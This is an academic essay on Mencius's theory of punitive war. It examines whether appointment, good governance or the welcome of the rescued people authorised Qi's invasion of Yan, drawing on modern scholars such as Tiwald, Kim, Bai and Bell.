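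Confucius expresses a similar idea in *Analects* 16.2. When the Way prevails in the world, he says, ritual, music and military expeditions come from the Son of Heaven. When it does not, they come from the regional lords, who rarely keep this power for ten generations. If it falls to the lords' great officers, they rarely keep it for five. Daily Philosophy's *Confucianism and Just War*, an introductory essay, also attributes to Confucius the view that only the Zhou king could authorise a punitive expedition. Many scholars think this part of the *Analects* is late, so the words may not be Confucius's own, but they are still good evidence that early Confucians considered punitive war a royal prerogative.

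### Tiwald's argument from appointment

Tiwald (2008) makes the fullest modern case for this view in *A Right of Rebellion in the Mengzi?*, which argues against scholars who credit Mencius with a popular right of rebellion. He mainly asks who may overthrow a tyrant, but he includes the prince of a neighbouring state among the candidates and notes that such a prince would be leading a punitive expedition, so his argument also applies to Qi.

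He begins with the word *li* 吏, "officer" or "official". Noble ranks in Mencius's time usually went with hereditary posts, but an official served much more at the discretion of whoever had appointed him. Mencius chose this word for someone with a job, though he often spoke of sages, worthies and humane men and could have said that only one of these might attack Yan.

Mencius's comparison with the chief judge also supports this view. He says that the chief judge may execute a murderer, not that the wisest man in the district may, or whoever is most certain of the murderer's guilt. As Tiwald observes, a person can be qualified for a post without holding it, and someone who would enforce the law better than the town's appointed officer must still leave the job to him. Tiwald argues that social order depends on an authority whom everyone can recognise and who was appointed through a procedure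 everyone can recognise. Without such an authority, villagers would each enforce the law against their neighbours.

Tiwald then asks who appoints the Heaven-appointed officer. He defines a political appointment as giving someone a position that obliges others to obey its holder in certain matters, when the giver is free to grant or withhold it. A ruler appoints his chief judge in this sense and can dismiss him. To find out who appoints the ruler, Tiwald turns to 5A.5 and 5A.6, where Mencius discusses how the sage kings came to the throne.

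In 5A.5 the disciple Wan Zhang asks whether Yao gave the empire to Shun. Mencius says no, because the Son of Heaven cannot give the empire to anyone. He can recommend a man to Heaven, as a lord can recommend a man to the Son of Heaven, but he cannot make Heaven accept. When Yao put Shun in charge of the sacrifices and public affairs, the spirits were pleased and the people were content, which showed that Heaven had accepted him.

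Mencius adds that after Yao died, Shun withdrew to make way for Yao's son. The lords came to Shun's court anyway, people brought him their lawsuits, and singers praised him. He took the throne only after this. Mencius says that if Shun had moved into Yao's palace and forced out the son, it would have been usurpation and not a gift from Heaven. Shun would have been equally virtuous and popular in either case. This is about as direct a statement as Mencius makes that the best man for a position can still take it wrongfully.

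In *The Concept of “a Trust” and Its Relevance*, Lee and Kim (2021) connect this passage with the case of Yan. They compare Mencius's ruler to a trustee in English law, who legally owns property but must use it for its intended purpose and cannot simply give it away. For this reason, Yao could not give the empire to Shun, and Zikuai could not give Yan to Zizhi. John Locke also described government as a trust, but in his account the people grant it and judge whether the ruler has broken it. Lee and Kim argue that for Mencius, Heaven grants the trust. The people are in the position of the wife and children whom a traveller leaves with a friend in 1B.6, who suffer if the friend neglects them but did not make the arrangement.

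Lee and Kim acknowledge that Mencius did not have the legal concept of a trust and that he left some room for a different reading. In 5A.5 he also says that the people gave Shun the empire, and he quotes a line about Heaven seeing and hearing as the people do. If Heaven's will is just the people's will, then the people appointed Shun. But Mencius consistently places Heaven above the Son of Heaven and says that Heaven grants the empire. He treats the people's response as the way to find out what Heaven has decided.

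In 5A.6 Mencius says that a commoner can possess the empire only if he has the virtue of Yao or Shun and a recommendation from the Son of Heaven. Confucius never possessed it, Mencius says, because he lacked the recommendation. This makes Confucius the hardest case for anyone who thinks that virtue alone confers authority. But a recommendation did not guarantee success. King Yu recommended his minister Yi to Heaven, but Yi had served for only seven years when Yu died, and the people turned to Yu's son instead.

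Tiwald concludes that Mencius put proper appointment ahead of merit, so that if a king passes over a sage for his own mediocre son, his subjects must obey the son. The example of Confucius supports this only for commoners. Mencius treats those who inherit their position as a separate case, and nobody recommended Tang or King Wu, who already had lands of their own when they marched. For a king like Xuan, Confucius's example shows only that even the greatest virtue does not by itself entitle a man to act as a ruler.

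### Why the officer must already be a ruler

Mencius allowed people to set aside the normal rules of succession when a ruler was as bad as Jie or Zhòu. Tiwald argues that Mencius still ruled out a revolt led by an exceptional commoner, even if nobody better placed was willing to lead one, because of how Heaven makes its approval known.

The popular approval Heaven requires depends on how a man comes to power. When a king's chosen successor takes over, the people need only be content with him. Someone who wants to displace a ruler must meet a far stricter test, which Tiwald finds in the definition of the Heaven-appointed officer in 2A.5. People must look up to him as children look up to a parent. They come to feel this way because of how he has treated them, for example by lowering their taxes or making his fields and markets places where they want to work and trade. Tiwald takes their affection,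 not their political judgment, as the sign of Heaven's will. A commoner has no taxes to lower, so he cannot show that Heaven has chosen him, however well he might govern.

The territory need not be large, since Mencius thought a true king could start from a hundred *li* square. But a candidate must already have earned the people's love. Tiwald does not accept a prediction that they *would* love him if he took the throne, even a well-informed one. This is an important restriction on invaders, because would-be conquerors are usually sure they would govern better than the man they want to replace.

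Tiwald accepts that this rule has tragic results. A potential sage among the commoners must endure even the worst tyrant, and so must everyone else until a qualified leader appears. They may withhold their love from their rulers and refuse to die for them, but they may not rise up on their own. Inside the state, only ministers from the ruler's own family have a clear right to remove him. In 5B.9 Mencius says that they may depose him if he has committed serious faults and ignored repeated warnings. Ministers from other families can only leave, though Mencius does not suggest that the relatives are better men.

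Someone might be fit to remove a tyrant without being fit to succeed him, and Tiwald considers the possibility that Mencius failed to distinguish the two roles. He answers that whoever organises a successful overthrow will probably end up in power. Even if that were not so, he adds, nobody could know that a leader was able to win and willing to hand over power afterwards without first seeing him in high office. King Xuan's conduct in Yan supports the first part of this answer, since he kept what he conquered. But Mencius told him in 1B.11 to set up a ruler for Yan and withdraw, so Mencius could at least imagine an invader who did not become the new ruler.

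King Xuan was already a ruler, so this requirement alone did not disqualify him, though he still needed Heaven's approval.

### Prince Shuwu of Wey

Tao (2026), in *Shuwu's Tragedy*, supports Tiwald with an incident from three centuries before Mencius. It gives some idea of what happens when people who are in the right try to punish a ruler without the standing to do so. In 632 BCE the small state of Wey was in conflict with Jin, the strongest power in the north, and Wey's ruler, Duke Cheng, fled. His younger brother Shuwu took over his duties and settled the conflict. Shuwu intended to give the throne back, but the duke had him killed. The minister Yuan Xuan then escaped to Jin and accused Duke Cheng before its ruler, the hegemon Duke Wen. More killing followed at Wey's court.

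The *Zuozhuan*, an early commentary on the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, gives a more complicated account of the murder. Shuwu was washing his hair when he heard that his brother, the duke of Wey, had come home. He ran out happily to meet him, holding his wet hair, and men riding ahead of the duke shot him. The duke wept over the body and had the archer killed. Duke Wen heard the case, found against the duke of Wey and sent him as a prisoner to the Zhou king. Yuan Xuan went home and put another prince on the throne. Two years later, after the ruler of Lu had secured the duke's release with gifts of jade, the duke arranged the deaths of Yuan Xuan and the new ruler and took back his state.

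Tao's main evidence is a long debate among Neo-Confucians, who revived and reworked Confucianism from the Song dynasty onwards, over whether a minister had any right to denounce his ruler for brutality. Tao argues that the case strongly supports Tiwald's reading of Mencius, and asks whether Mencius would put chastening a tyrant or restoring order first. In *The Master Said*, the editorial introducing Tao's article, Rošker (2026) describes the model Tao draws from the case as resistance through moral admonition rather than revolutionary force.

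The principle appears most clearly in the *Discourses of the States*, an early collection of speeches. There Duke Wen asks the Zhou king for permission to execute the prisoner, and the king refuses. He says that rulers and ministers cannot bring lawsuits against each other, and that although Yuan Xuan is in the right, nobody should listen to him. If ministers could sue their rulers, sons would soon be suing their fathers. The compilers may well have written this speech themselves, but in it the king draws the same distinction that Mencius later drew about Yan, between a guilty man and a person entitled to punish him.

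The case is weaker evidence about Mencius himself. He does not discuss it, and the commentators whom Tao studies wrote more than a thousand years after him, under emperors who had good reason to discourage ministers from denouncing their sovereigns. It also concerns a minister's complaint against his own lord, not a war between equal states. And not all of the disorder in Wey counts against Yuan Xuan. Respect for rank did not restore order there, since the Zhou king, who had the highest authority in the case, released a ruler whom Jin had found guilty, and that ruler went home and killed again.

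Duke Wen's behaviour is more useful for judging Qi. He had the army and had made up his mind, but he still sent his prisoner to the king. So in 632 even the most powerful lord in China thought it worthwhile to involve the Son of Heaven in punishing another lord.

### The king whom Mencius never mentions

If punitive war required the Son of Heaven's permission, Mencius could have told Qi to ask for it. There was a Zhou king to ask, King Nan, who came to the throne at about the time of the invasion and reigned until 256 BCE. Yet Mencius never mentions him in the passages about Yan. He does not tell Shen Tong that the Zhou king should judge Yan's case, or tell King Xuan to report to the Zhou king afterwards.

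Perhaps he thought it pointless to mention a king with so little power. But rulers still valued Zhou's approval, and King Xuan's family had once obtained it. His ancestors were ministers in Qi who took the state from its old ruling house, and in 386 BCE the Zhou king recognised Xuan's great-grandfather as its lord. This history may give more force to Mencius's remark about one Yan attacking another, since Xuan's ancestors had done in Qi much what Zizhi did in Yan. It also shows that royal recognition did not guarantee a good title, since the Zhou king granted it to a family that had already taken the state.

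Mencius not only ignored the Zhou king but also encouraged regional rulers to take his place. In 1B.5, King Xuan says that people are advising him to pull down the Hall of Light, a building in his territory where, according to the earliest commentator, Zhou kings had once received the lords on their eastern tours. Mencius replies that the hall is for a true king, and that Xuan should leave it standing if he wants to govern like one.

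Elsewhere Mencius speaks of a true king as someone who has yet to appear. In 6B.8 he tells a general of Lu that the Son of Heaven's domain should be a thousand *li* square and a lord's only a hundred, and asks whether Lu, now five times its proper size, would grow or shrink "if a true royal ruler were to arise". In 6B.4 he tells Song Keng that a state whose people treat one another humanely and rightly always rises to royal rule. He plainly did not believe that the Zhou king of his day had a lasting claim to the throne, or that a new king would need that king's consent.

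This rules out the simplest version of the first view, in which the authority to punish comes from the reigning Son of Heaven. Its defenders can answer that Mencius said "Heaven-appointed officer", not "king's officer". In 5A.5 Heaven stands above the Son of Heaven as he stands above the lords, so Heaven can appoint someone directly when the king can no longer act or has become a tyrant. On this reading, Tang and Wu could rightly march against their own kings because Heaven, a king's only superior, had commissioned them.

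The answer fits Mencius's words well and also fits the history. Xunzi, the leading Confucian of the following century, lived after royal authority had entirely gone, and Daily Philosophy reports that he allowed any king who followed the Confucian way to conduct punitive expeditions. On this reading, Mencius would have taken an intermediate position, keeping the idea of an appointment but no longer looking to the Zhou king to make it.

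But the change makes the first view much less appealing. Tiwald cared so much about appointment because people need a clear and widely recognised way to tell who holds authority. A chief judge meets this need easily, since anyone who doubts him can ask the ruler. When Heaven makes the appointment, there is nobody to ask, and an invader who wrongly believes he has been appointed will probably find out only after the war has begun.

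Tiwald recognises the danger that rival factions could claim Heaven's support by pointing to different disasters, one blaming a flood on one prince and another blaming a plague on his competitor. He thinks this is why Mencius made the people's devotion the decisive sign. It is better evidence than floods, because anyone can see which state farmers are moving to and which roads merchants prefer. But the ruler who wants to invade judges this evidence himself, since no official has the job of doing so, and he may be as easily persuaded as King Xuan was by his fifty-day conquest of Yan.

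Tang and Wu also did not go through anything like the procedure in 5A.5. A king recommended Shun, who served him for twenty-eight years before taking the throne. Jie and Zhòu recommended nobody to replace them. If a ruler who marches against a tyrant needs no recommendation, the only remaining sign of appointment is the people's devotion, which a ruler earns by governing well. Defenders of the first view can still insist that he must earn this devotion before he marches, and that a just cause does not entitle him to appoint himself. That is enough to condemn an invasion launched because the neighbour was weak. But it makes a ruler's standing depend on his record at home, so judging whether King Xuan could be Heaven's officer would have required examining how he treated the people of Qi.

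## Second view: only a ruler who governs well may punish another

Apart from his remarks on Yan, Mencius uses the term "Heaven-appointed officer" only in 2A.5. There he explains how a ruler becomes one by describing policies on markets, borders and farmland, and he does not mention any appointment. Supporters of the second view conclude that governing well is what qualifies a ruler to punish another state, and that a ruler who governs badly may not do so, however guilty the other state's rulers are.

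### Five policies and no enemy

In Legge's translation of 2A.5 (Chinese Text Project, *Gong Sun Chou I*), the ruler honours worthy men and gives office to able ones, so scholars everywhere want to serve at his court. In the market he charges rent for the shops but does not tax the goods, or he regulates the trade and charges no rent either. His border officers inspect travellers but collect no duties. His farmers help to cultivate a public field and pay no other tax. He also spares householders two other levies, whose exact nature is obscure. Traders then want to store their goods in his market, farmers want to plough his fields, and people in general want to become his subjects. Mencius's word for these new subjects, *meng* 氓, means settlers from elsewhere, according to the notes in Chung Hwa Book's bilingual edition.

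Mencius continues that the people of neighbouring states will look up to this ruler as a parent. Anyone who led them against him would be leading children to attack their own parents, and Mencius says nobody has ever succeeded at that. The ruler therefore has no enemy, and "he who has no enemy in the kingdom is the minister of Heaven".

This reasoning explains why nobody could successfully attack such a ruler, but Mencius does not add that the ruler may attack others. That permission comes only from 2B.8. Mencius comes closer to connecting the two ideas in 2B.1 (also on Chinese Text Project), where he says that a ruler who has the Way gains many helpers and one who has lost it gains few. In the extreme case, the whole world follows the good ruler, while even the bad ruler's relatives desert him. The good ruler may not need to fight, but he will win if he does.

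The Chinese phrase for "no enemy", *wu di* 無敵, can also mean "no equal". Mencius uses *di* in 7B.2 when he says that states of equal rank do not punish one another, so that rule would not restrain a ruler who has no equal. Mencius does not make this connection, but it would explain how Tang and King Wu could wage punitive expeditions against their own kings. They would have been superior in virtue, though not in rank.

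Mencius thought of virtue as a kind of rank. In 6A.16 he calls humaneness and righteousness the nobility of Heaven, and the titles of duke and minister the nobility of man. In the next passage he remarks that the powerful Zhao Meng can take back the honours he has given. But Mencius did not think virtue replaced rank everywhere. In 2B.2 he says that rank counts for most at court, and virtue for most in guiding the people.

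Someone who holds the first view can accept all five policies as evidence that Heaven has appointed a ruler, and the Chung Hwa notes likewise define Heaven's officer as a man who governs the people by Heaven's mandate. For a ruler who already has a state, the two views usually give the same answer, because Mencius says that every ruler who governed this way became a true king.

The two views differ over the hegemons. Kim (2017), in *Confucian Humanitarian Intervention*, notes that the other lords chose the hegemon as their senior and the Zhou king appointed him to protect the royal court from rebels and foreign enemies. In Kim's view, the hegemon thereby filled the role of Heaven's officer. If appointment were enough, Mencius should have had some respect for the hegemons' wars, but he had none. In 2A.3 he complains that a hegemon uses force and only pretends to be humane, so people submit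 because they are too weak to resist. A defender of appointment could reply that a general commission to protect the court did not authorize every war a hegemon chose to fight. But Mencius criticizes the hegemons' character there without asking who had commissioned them.

Reading 2B.8 in the light of 2A.5 carries some risk, because "Heaven-appointed officer" might not mean the same thing in both. Brooks and Brooks doubt that the *Mencius* has a single author, because basic terms change their meaning from one passage to another. "Good government", for instance, is a term of praise in 2A.1 but something the people fear in 7A.14. Such a change seems less likely for a rare and striking term like "Heaven-appointed officer" than for an everyday phrase, especially as both its uses are in Book 2 and concern a ruler's strength or right against other states.

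A greater difficulty is that good rulers did have enemies. Duke Wen of Teng came close to governing humanely, yet when larger states threatened him, Mencius could only suggest deepening his moats and raising his walls, or leaving. In *Against Political Equality*, Bai thinks that Mencius sometimes exaggerated the power of good government to encourage rulers. Bai finds a more practical account in 1A.7, where Mencius tells King Xuan that Qi holds only a ninth of the known world and cannot conquer the rest, but that scholars, farmers and merchants would move to Qi if he governed humanely. Land was plentiful and labour scarce, so Bai reasons that new settlers would make the state richer and supply it with soldiers.

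On this account good government makes a state stronger, but only slowly, and a small state may not survive long enough to benefit. If a ruler must have no enemies to be Heaven's officer, then the duke of Teng failed to qualify because his neighbours were strong, which seems an odd reason to deny him moral authority. The second view is more plausible if the duke's conduct could give him the standing to punish a tyrant even though he lacked the army to do it.

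### One burst of anger

In 1B.3, Mencius urges King Xuan to pacify the world as Kings Wen and Wu had done, but the conversation begins with a question about how to deal with neighbouring states. Mencius first recommends patience. He says that a humane ruler of a large state will serve a small one, as Tang served the state of Ge, and that such a ruler delights in Heaven. He turns to war only when the king confesses that he loves valour.

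In the Chinese Text Project version, Mencius distinguishes small valour from great valour. A man with small valour grips his sword, glares and asks who dares to oppose him, but he can match one opponent at most. King Wu showed great valour when he was ashamed that one man was behaving violently in the world. A ruler shows small valour when angered by an insult to himself and great valour when angered by harm to the people.

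Mencius also quotes lines from the *Book of Documents*, an early collection of royal speeches. In them, the speaker declares that Heaven made rulers and teachers for the people so that they would assist God on High, and that he is there to deal with the guilty and the innocent alike. The lines can support the first view, since they describe ruling as a post that Heaven created, but every ruler holds that post, including the tyrants. Mencius also applies the lines to a regional king whom nobody had commissioned to punish anyone, and he asks the king only to enlarge his valour, not to seek a commission.

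King Wen is an uncertain precedent for this view because his campaigns may have had a superior's permission. Sima Qian records that the last Shang king gave him ceremonial weapons and the authority to make war. But Mencius does not mention this grant, and he praises King Wu in the same terms as King Wen, although Wu attacked the Shang king, whose permission he would have needed.

Mencius's remarks on valour in 2A.2 show both the appeal and the danger of the second view. He repeats Confucius's account of great valour, in which a man who examines himself and finds that he is not in the right should fear even a poor man in coarse clothing. If he finds that he is in the right, he will go forward against thousands. This is a good rule for someone facing a hostile crowd alone, but it is dangerous for a king, who commands an army and is the only judge of whether he is in the right.

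### King Xuan's record at home

Mencius believed that King Xuan could become Heaven's officer. In 2A.1 he explains that Qi already had as much territory as the great dynasties at their height, and so many people that cocks crowing and dogs barking could be heard all the way to its borders. It needed only humane government. After so much tyranny, he thought, people would welcome such government as if they had been cut down from hanging by their heels.

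King Xuan of Qi never provided good government. In 1B.2 he wonders why his subjects think his park is too large when King Wen's was bigger. Mencius answers that King Wen let people gather firewood and hunt rabbits in his park, while anyone who killed a deer in King Xuan's faced the same punishment as a murderer. In 1B.5 Mencius describes King Wen's government, which resembles the programme in 2A.5. It took a ninth of the farmers' produce, inspected goods at markets and borders without taxing them, and looked after widows, orphans and old people without families before anyone else. The king calls this excellent, but when Mencius asks why he does not practise it, he blames his weakness for wealth and then his weakness for women.

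In 1A.7 Mencius recalls that King Xuan of Qi once spared an ox on its way to sacrifice because he could not bear its frightened look. Mencius takes this as proof that the king had the compassion a true king needs, and asks why his kindness reached an animal but not his own people.

On this view, a ruler does not gain the right to punish a tyrant simply by being less of a tyrant himself, because the standard he must meet does not depend on how bad his neighbour is. A defender of the war could argue that Qi was better governed than Yan, which was in the middle of a civil war. Mencius had already answered this kind of argument in 1A.3, when King Hui of Liang boasted that he took more trouble over his people than his neighbours did. Mencius asked him whether soldiers who run fifty paces from a battle may laugh at others who run a hundred, and the king agreed that they may not, since they had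 all run away.

That standard is very high. Mencius says in 2A.2 that Confucius and the other sages would not have killed one innocent person even to gain the whole world. King Xuan would have failed to meet it before the war, and his army's killings in Yan left no doubt that he failed.

### From human nature to war

This explains the remark that Qi's invasion was "one Yan attacking another Yan". Like Zhu Xi, Kim takes it to mean that Qi was as bad as Yan. Kim argues that Mencius changed what qualified a ruler to punish others. In the Zhou order, rulers qualified by ritual rank. After that order collapsed, Mencius kept the old language of Heaven's officer but made virtue the qualification.

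In Kim's reading, the Mandate of Heaven becomes a moral charge that anyone can take up, where it had once been the possession of a royal house. The argument leads from Mencius's belief that human nature is good to a justification of war, and it has five steps:

1. Everyone is born with the beginnings of virtue. In 2A.6 Mencius's evidence is the alarm that anyone would feel at seeing a child about to fall into a well.
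2. People who develop these beginnings fully come to know their own nature, and through it they know and serve Heaven, as Mencius says in 7A.1.
3. Serving Heaven therefore depends on moral effort, and a person of any rank can do it.
4. A ruler who has made this effort cannot bear to see people suffer. He governs humanely, and he also cares about people outside his borders.
5. When a tyrant makes his own people suffer, this ruler may act for Heaven and remove him by force.

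The last step is the hardest to justify. Compassion gives a ruler a reason to help a tyrant's subjects, but it does not obviously give him authority over them or their government. Most people would feel alarm for the child at the well, but most of them have no right to command an army. Mencius's examples of the chief judge and Confucius also suggest that virtue alone does not give someone authority. The second view must therefore require a ruler to have both a throne and virtue, and the argument from human nature explains only why virtue matters.

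This view also assumes that a good man will govern well. According to a review of Kim's 2020 book *Theorizing Confucian Virtue Politics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kim attributes to Mencius a "strong virtue monism", in which a ruler's personal and political virtue entirely agree. Confucius and Xunzi accepted that a person could have one without the other. Their example was Guan Zhong, the minister who made Duke Huan of Qi a hegemon and brought lasting benefits despite his personal failings. Mencius dismissed this example, and in 2A.1 he tells of a man who flushed with anger when someone compared him to Guan Zhong. On Mencius's view, a capable but unscrupulous government may not punish a tyrant, even if it would do the job well. The reviewer admires the book but occasionally worries that Kim's account of intervention by virtuous rulers is naive.

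### Who certifies the ruler's virtue

Other scholars had been more hopeful about using Mencius today. Twiss and Chan, in *Classical Confucianism, Punitive Expeditions, and Humanitarian Intervention*, find that the Confucian expedition closely resembles the "responsibility to protect". This doctrine, which world leaders endorsed at the United Nations in 2005, holds that other states should respond when a government manifestly fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes. Some writers also hoped that Mencius's strict conditions would restrain China's conduct abroad. Kim reconstructs Mencius's theory to show why it cannot be used in these ways as it stands.

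Kim's first objection is that a ruler can certify his own virtue, a problem he calls virtue's self-indulgence. If good character gives a ruler the authority to invade, any ruler sincerely convinced of his own goodness will think he has that authority. Kim quotes King Xuan's remark about Heaven and his quick victory. A cynical king could say this without believing it, but a sincere one may be more dangerous because he has no reason to stop.

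Bai's account of Mencius contains a partial answer. He argues that a ruler's own claim to be humane is never enough, and that Mencius looked for outward signs. One sign is that the people are willing to die for their state alongside their ruler. Another is that they follow him into exile. In 1B.15, an ancestor of the Zhou kings gave up his land to invaders because he did not want his people to die for it, and his people followed him like a crowd going to market. People may cheer a bad ruler out of fear, but they are unlikely to leave their homes to stay with him once he has lost power.

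The policies in 2A.5 are also easier to check than a ruler's heart. Anyone can find out whether a state taxes goods at its border or whether farmers are moving in. King Hui of Liang thought himself the most conscientious ruler of his day, but he began to have doubts when he noticed that his population was not growing, and he asked Mencius why. Kim's objection therefore has less force against a ruler whose claim rests on his policies than against one who appeals to his inner virtue.

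It still has some force, because the king who wants to march still judges that evidence himself. Good government at home is also poor evidence of how a ruler will behave abroad. Bai mentions King Leopold II of Belgium, who promoted rights and liberties in his own country but brutally colonized and promoted mass killing in Africa. Bai uses the example to criticize nationalism, but it also counts against treating a good domestic record as permission to intervene. Mencius could reply that Leopold was never humane, since humane feeling does not stop at a border. That is probably true, but people could not have known it from how Leopold treated the Belgians.

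Kim's second objection is that people who do not share Confucian beliefs have no reason to accept the justification. The people invaded may be Muslims, Christians or liberals, with their own views about human nature and political authority, and many of them will reject the argument that a government may invade because its leaders have cultivated their Heaven-given nature. Plenty of thinkers disagreed with Mencius even in his own day, though Qi and Yan at least shared the traditions about Heaven and the founding kings.

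Bai's defence of Mencius suggests a reply. He argues that intervention should depend on whether people feel that their own government is making them suffer, which is less controversial than whether it has violated a right that outsiders believe in. This test helps to show that a government is liable to intervention, since people of very different beliefs can recognise starvation or massacre. It is much less helpful in showing who has the standing to intervene. Bai would leave the decision to a coalition of humane states instead of the United Nations, and states outside the coalition would certainly ask who had declared its members humane.

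### Justifying the war to three audiences

Kim's remedy is to make the theory democratic. A government that wants to intervene must morally justify the war to its own people, to the people whose country it means to enter, and then to international society. Virtue is no longer enough by itself, because the people who will fight the war or live with its results must be given reasons they can accept.

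Justifying a war to each audience addresses part of the problem. A leader who has to persuade his own citizens cannot rely on his private conviction that he is good. The people of the invaded country can say whether they want this particular rescuer, and other states can object to a conquest that its victims are too weak to resist. Kim believes that only democratic institutions can deal legitimately with deep moral disagreement, because they give equal consideration to every citizen's interests. But citizens can share their leader's good opinion of himself, so having to justify a popular war to them may do little to restrain it.

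Mencius offers something like a precedent for each audience. In 1B.7 he tells King Xuan to listen to the whole people before executing a man, and in 1B.11 he tells him to consult Yan about its next ruler and warns him that other states are mobilizing. Neither passage lets any of these groups make the decision. Several modern scholars compare the people in Mencius to a thermometer or barometer, because their contentment shows how well a ruler governs but they do not decide what he does. Kim goes further and doubts that Mencius wanted King Xuan to consult the common people of Yan. The word in 1B.11 is *zhong* 眾, not Mencius's usual *min* 民, and Kim takes it to mean a select group, such as trusted ministers from noble families. This is possible, but *zhong* ordinarily means "many people", as it does in 1B.1, where Mencius asks the king whether he would rather enjoy music with a few people or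 with many.

Kim allows philosophers to draw democratic conclusions from Mencius's belief in moral equality and human dignity, but he warns them not to attribute these conclusions to the historical Mencius. The warning is justified because Kim's theory and Mencius's can lead to opposite judgments about the same war. A government of ordinary moral quality that persuaded all three audiences would meet Kim's requirement but fall far short of the ruler in 2A.5. A sage king who could not persuade his own subjects would fail Kim's requirement, though Mencius might still have called him Heaven's officer.

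## Third view: an expedition is justified if it rescues people who welcome it

Supporters of the third view argue that a war against a tyrant is right if it frees people from serious suffering and those people welcome the invading army. They think this welcome is what matters, and people may give it whether or not anyone appointed the army's ruler, and however he governs at home.

The argument starts from Mencius's belief that government exists for the people. In 7B.14 he ranks the people first, the altars of the state second and the ruler last. In 4A.9 he says that a ruler wins the world by winning the people, and wins the people by winning their hearts. If a ruler's claim to his throne depends heavily on his subjects, they seem the right judges of an outsider who removes him, because they know how badly they have suffered and will have to live with the result.

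### Tang and the chief of Ge

The most important story for this view is in *Mencius* 3B.5 (*Teng Wen Gong II* in the Chinese Text Project). Mencius's disciple Wan Zhang was worried about Song, a small state whose ruler was setting out to govern like a true king while Qi and Chu were attacking it. Mencius answered with an episode from the early career of Tang, founder of the Shang.

Tang was living at Bo, next to the state of Ge, whose chief lived dissolutely and had stopped making sacrifices. Tang sent messengers to ask why. The chief said he had no animals to offer, so Tang sent him oxen and sheep, which the chief ate. When Tang asked again, the chief said he had no grain. Tang sent the people of Bo to plough for him, while the old and weak carried food to the workers. The chief led his own people out to rob the carriers of their wine, rice and millet, and killed those who would not hand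 them over, including a boy bringing millet and meat. Tang attacked Ge because of the boy's murder, and Mencius says everyone agreed that he did not want Ge's wealth but had gone "to avenge a common man and woman".

The chief was already failing in a public duty before he killed anyone. In 3B.3 Mencius quotes a ritual rule that a lord ploughs, with his people's help, to supply the grain for sacrifice, so when the chief gave a lack of grain as his excuse, he admitted another failure. But Tang responded to the neglected sacrifices by sending supplies and labour, and he used force only after the killings.

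The story supports the rescue view less than it seems to. The boy and the other victims came from Bo, so Tang was avenging his own subjects. The people of Ge appear only as the chief's accomplices in the robbery, and Mencius does not say that they suffered under him or welcomed Tang. A suspicious neighbour might also have suspected Tang of sending a crowd to farm Ge's land in order to provoke a quarrel.

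The idea of rescue first appears in how people elsewhere reacted to Tang. His punitive expedition against Ge was the first of eleven. Whichever way he marched, the tribes on the opposite side grumbled, "Why does he make us last?" They longed for him as people long for rain in a drought. They assumed his arrival would be good for them and objected only to the wait. In 1B.11 Mencius explains that after Ge the whole world trusted Tang. He had gone to war over a child who could do nothing for him, and people far away apparently concluded that he would take their troubles seriously too.

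The distant tribes' complaint is better evidence of what people want than a cheering crowd is. People with an army at their gates have a reason to look pleased, but these tribes had no army near them and risked nothing by keeping quiet. However, nobody can check whether they complained. Tang probably lived more than three centuries before the oldest surviving Chinese writing, and Mencius was repeating traditions that arose long after Tang's time.

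Mencius told the story to give advice about governing well, not to encourage an invasion. He went on to tell Wan Zhang that Song was not really practising royal government, and that if it were, people everywhere would want its ruler as their own and it would have nothing to fear from Qi and Chu. Supporters of the second view can therefore also cite the story.

### What counted as a welcome

The best-known sign of welcome in the *Mencius* is the food and drink that people bring out to the army. In 3B.5, Mencius describes a fuller welcome during King Wu's campaign against the Shang. Men of rank brought baskets of black and yellow silk to Zhou's men of rank, and the common people brought rice and congee to Zhou's common people. The people also declared that they would serve the Zhou king from then on, a greater commitment than feeding his soldiers.

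Another sign of welcome is that people go on trading in the markets and weeding their fields as Tang's army passes. This depends on the soldiers as much as on the people, since farmers will stay only if they do not expect the army to rob them. Mencius knew that they usually had reason to expect it. People brought rice to Tang's and Wu's soldiers voluntarily, but other armies would have taken it. In 1B.4 (Chinese Text Project) he repeats an old complaint that an army travelling with its ruler eats up the stores of grain, so the hungry go without.

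The last sign is that nobody resists. An incident in Zou, Mencius's home state, helps explain what this can mean. After a clash with Lu, Duke Mu of Zou complained that thirty-three of his officers had died and none of the people had died defending them. Mencius told him in 1B.12 not to blame the people, who had treated the officers as the officers had treated them. In years of famine, thousands of people had starved or fled while the duke's granaries were full, and not one officer had reported it.

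But the people of Zou had only refused to die for officials who had let them starve; they had not welcomed Lu. Soldiers who will not fight for a tyrant show that he has lost their loyalty, which is good evidence that he is liable to punishment. Their refusal is much weaker evidence that they want a particular foreigner to replace him. Gifts and pledges of service are stronger evidence of that because people have to make an effort to offer them.

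These signs are easier to observe than Heaven's will or a ruler's character, and people who have never heard of Confucius can recognise them. This gives the third view an advantage over the second, which relies on beliefs about virtue that the invaded people may not share.

### Bell's four conditions

The political philosopher Daniel Bell developed an influential modern version of this view. Bell (2009), in *War, Peace, and China’s Soft Power*, finds two kinds of just war in Mencius. One is self-defence, as in Mencius's advice to the duke of Teng. The other is the punitive expedition, which Bell compares to humanitarian intervention. He sets four conditions for it:

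1. The invaders must be trying to free people from a tyrant. Bell cites 1B.11, where Mencius says that Yan's ruler mistreated his people and that they expected King Xuan to save them.
2. The people must show in concrete ways that they welcome the invaders, and the welcome must last. Bell cites the food in 1B.10, 1B.11 and 3B.5, along with 7B.4, where the people of Shang bow to the ground before King Wu. For the need to keep their support, he relies on Mencius's rebuke to King Xuan in 1B.11.
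3. The ruler who launches the expedition must be at least potentially virtuous. Bell infers this from Mencius's willingness to advise flawed rulers, which suggests that he saw some seeds of virtue in them.
4. The leader must have some moral claim to the world's support. Bell's evidence is the sympathy for Tang after Ge and the complaints of the distant tribes, as Mencius recalls them in 1B.11.

The requirement of potential virtue is the weakest of these, both as a restraint on invaders and as an interpretation of Mencius. Mencius thought that everyone had the beginnings of virtue, so it would exclude almost nobody. King Xuan met it when he spared the ox. Mencius's willingness to teach a ruler implies that he thought the ruler could improve, not that the ruler was ready to punish others. Bell's justification for an invasion therefore depends mostly on the people's suffering and their welcome.

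The claim to the world's support can also be read in different ways. In the story of Tang, it rests on the feelings of ordinary people abroad. But Bell quotes a Chinese writer, Gong Gang, who applies Mencius's ideas to the two wars against Iraq and relies on official authorization instead. Gong considers the 1991 war justified because the United Nations approved it, and he compares this to the Son of Heaven correcting a guilty duke. He condemns the 2003 invasion because it lacked that approval. His reasoning is much closer to the first view, in which the right to punish comes from above.

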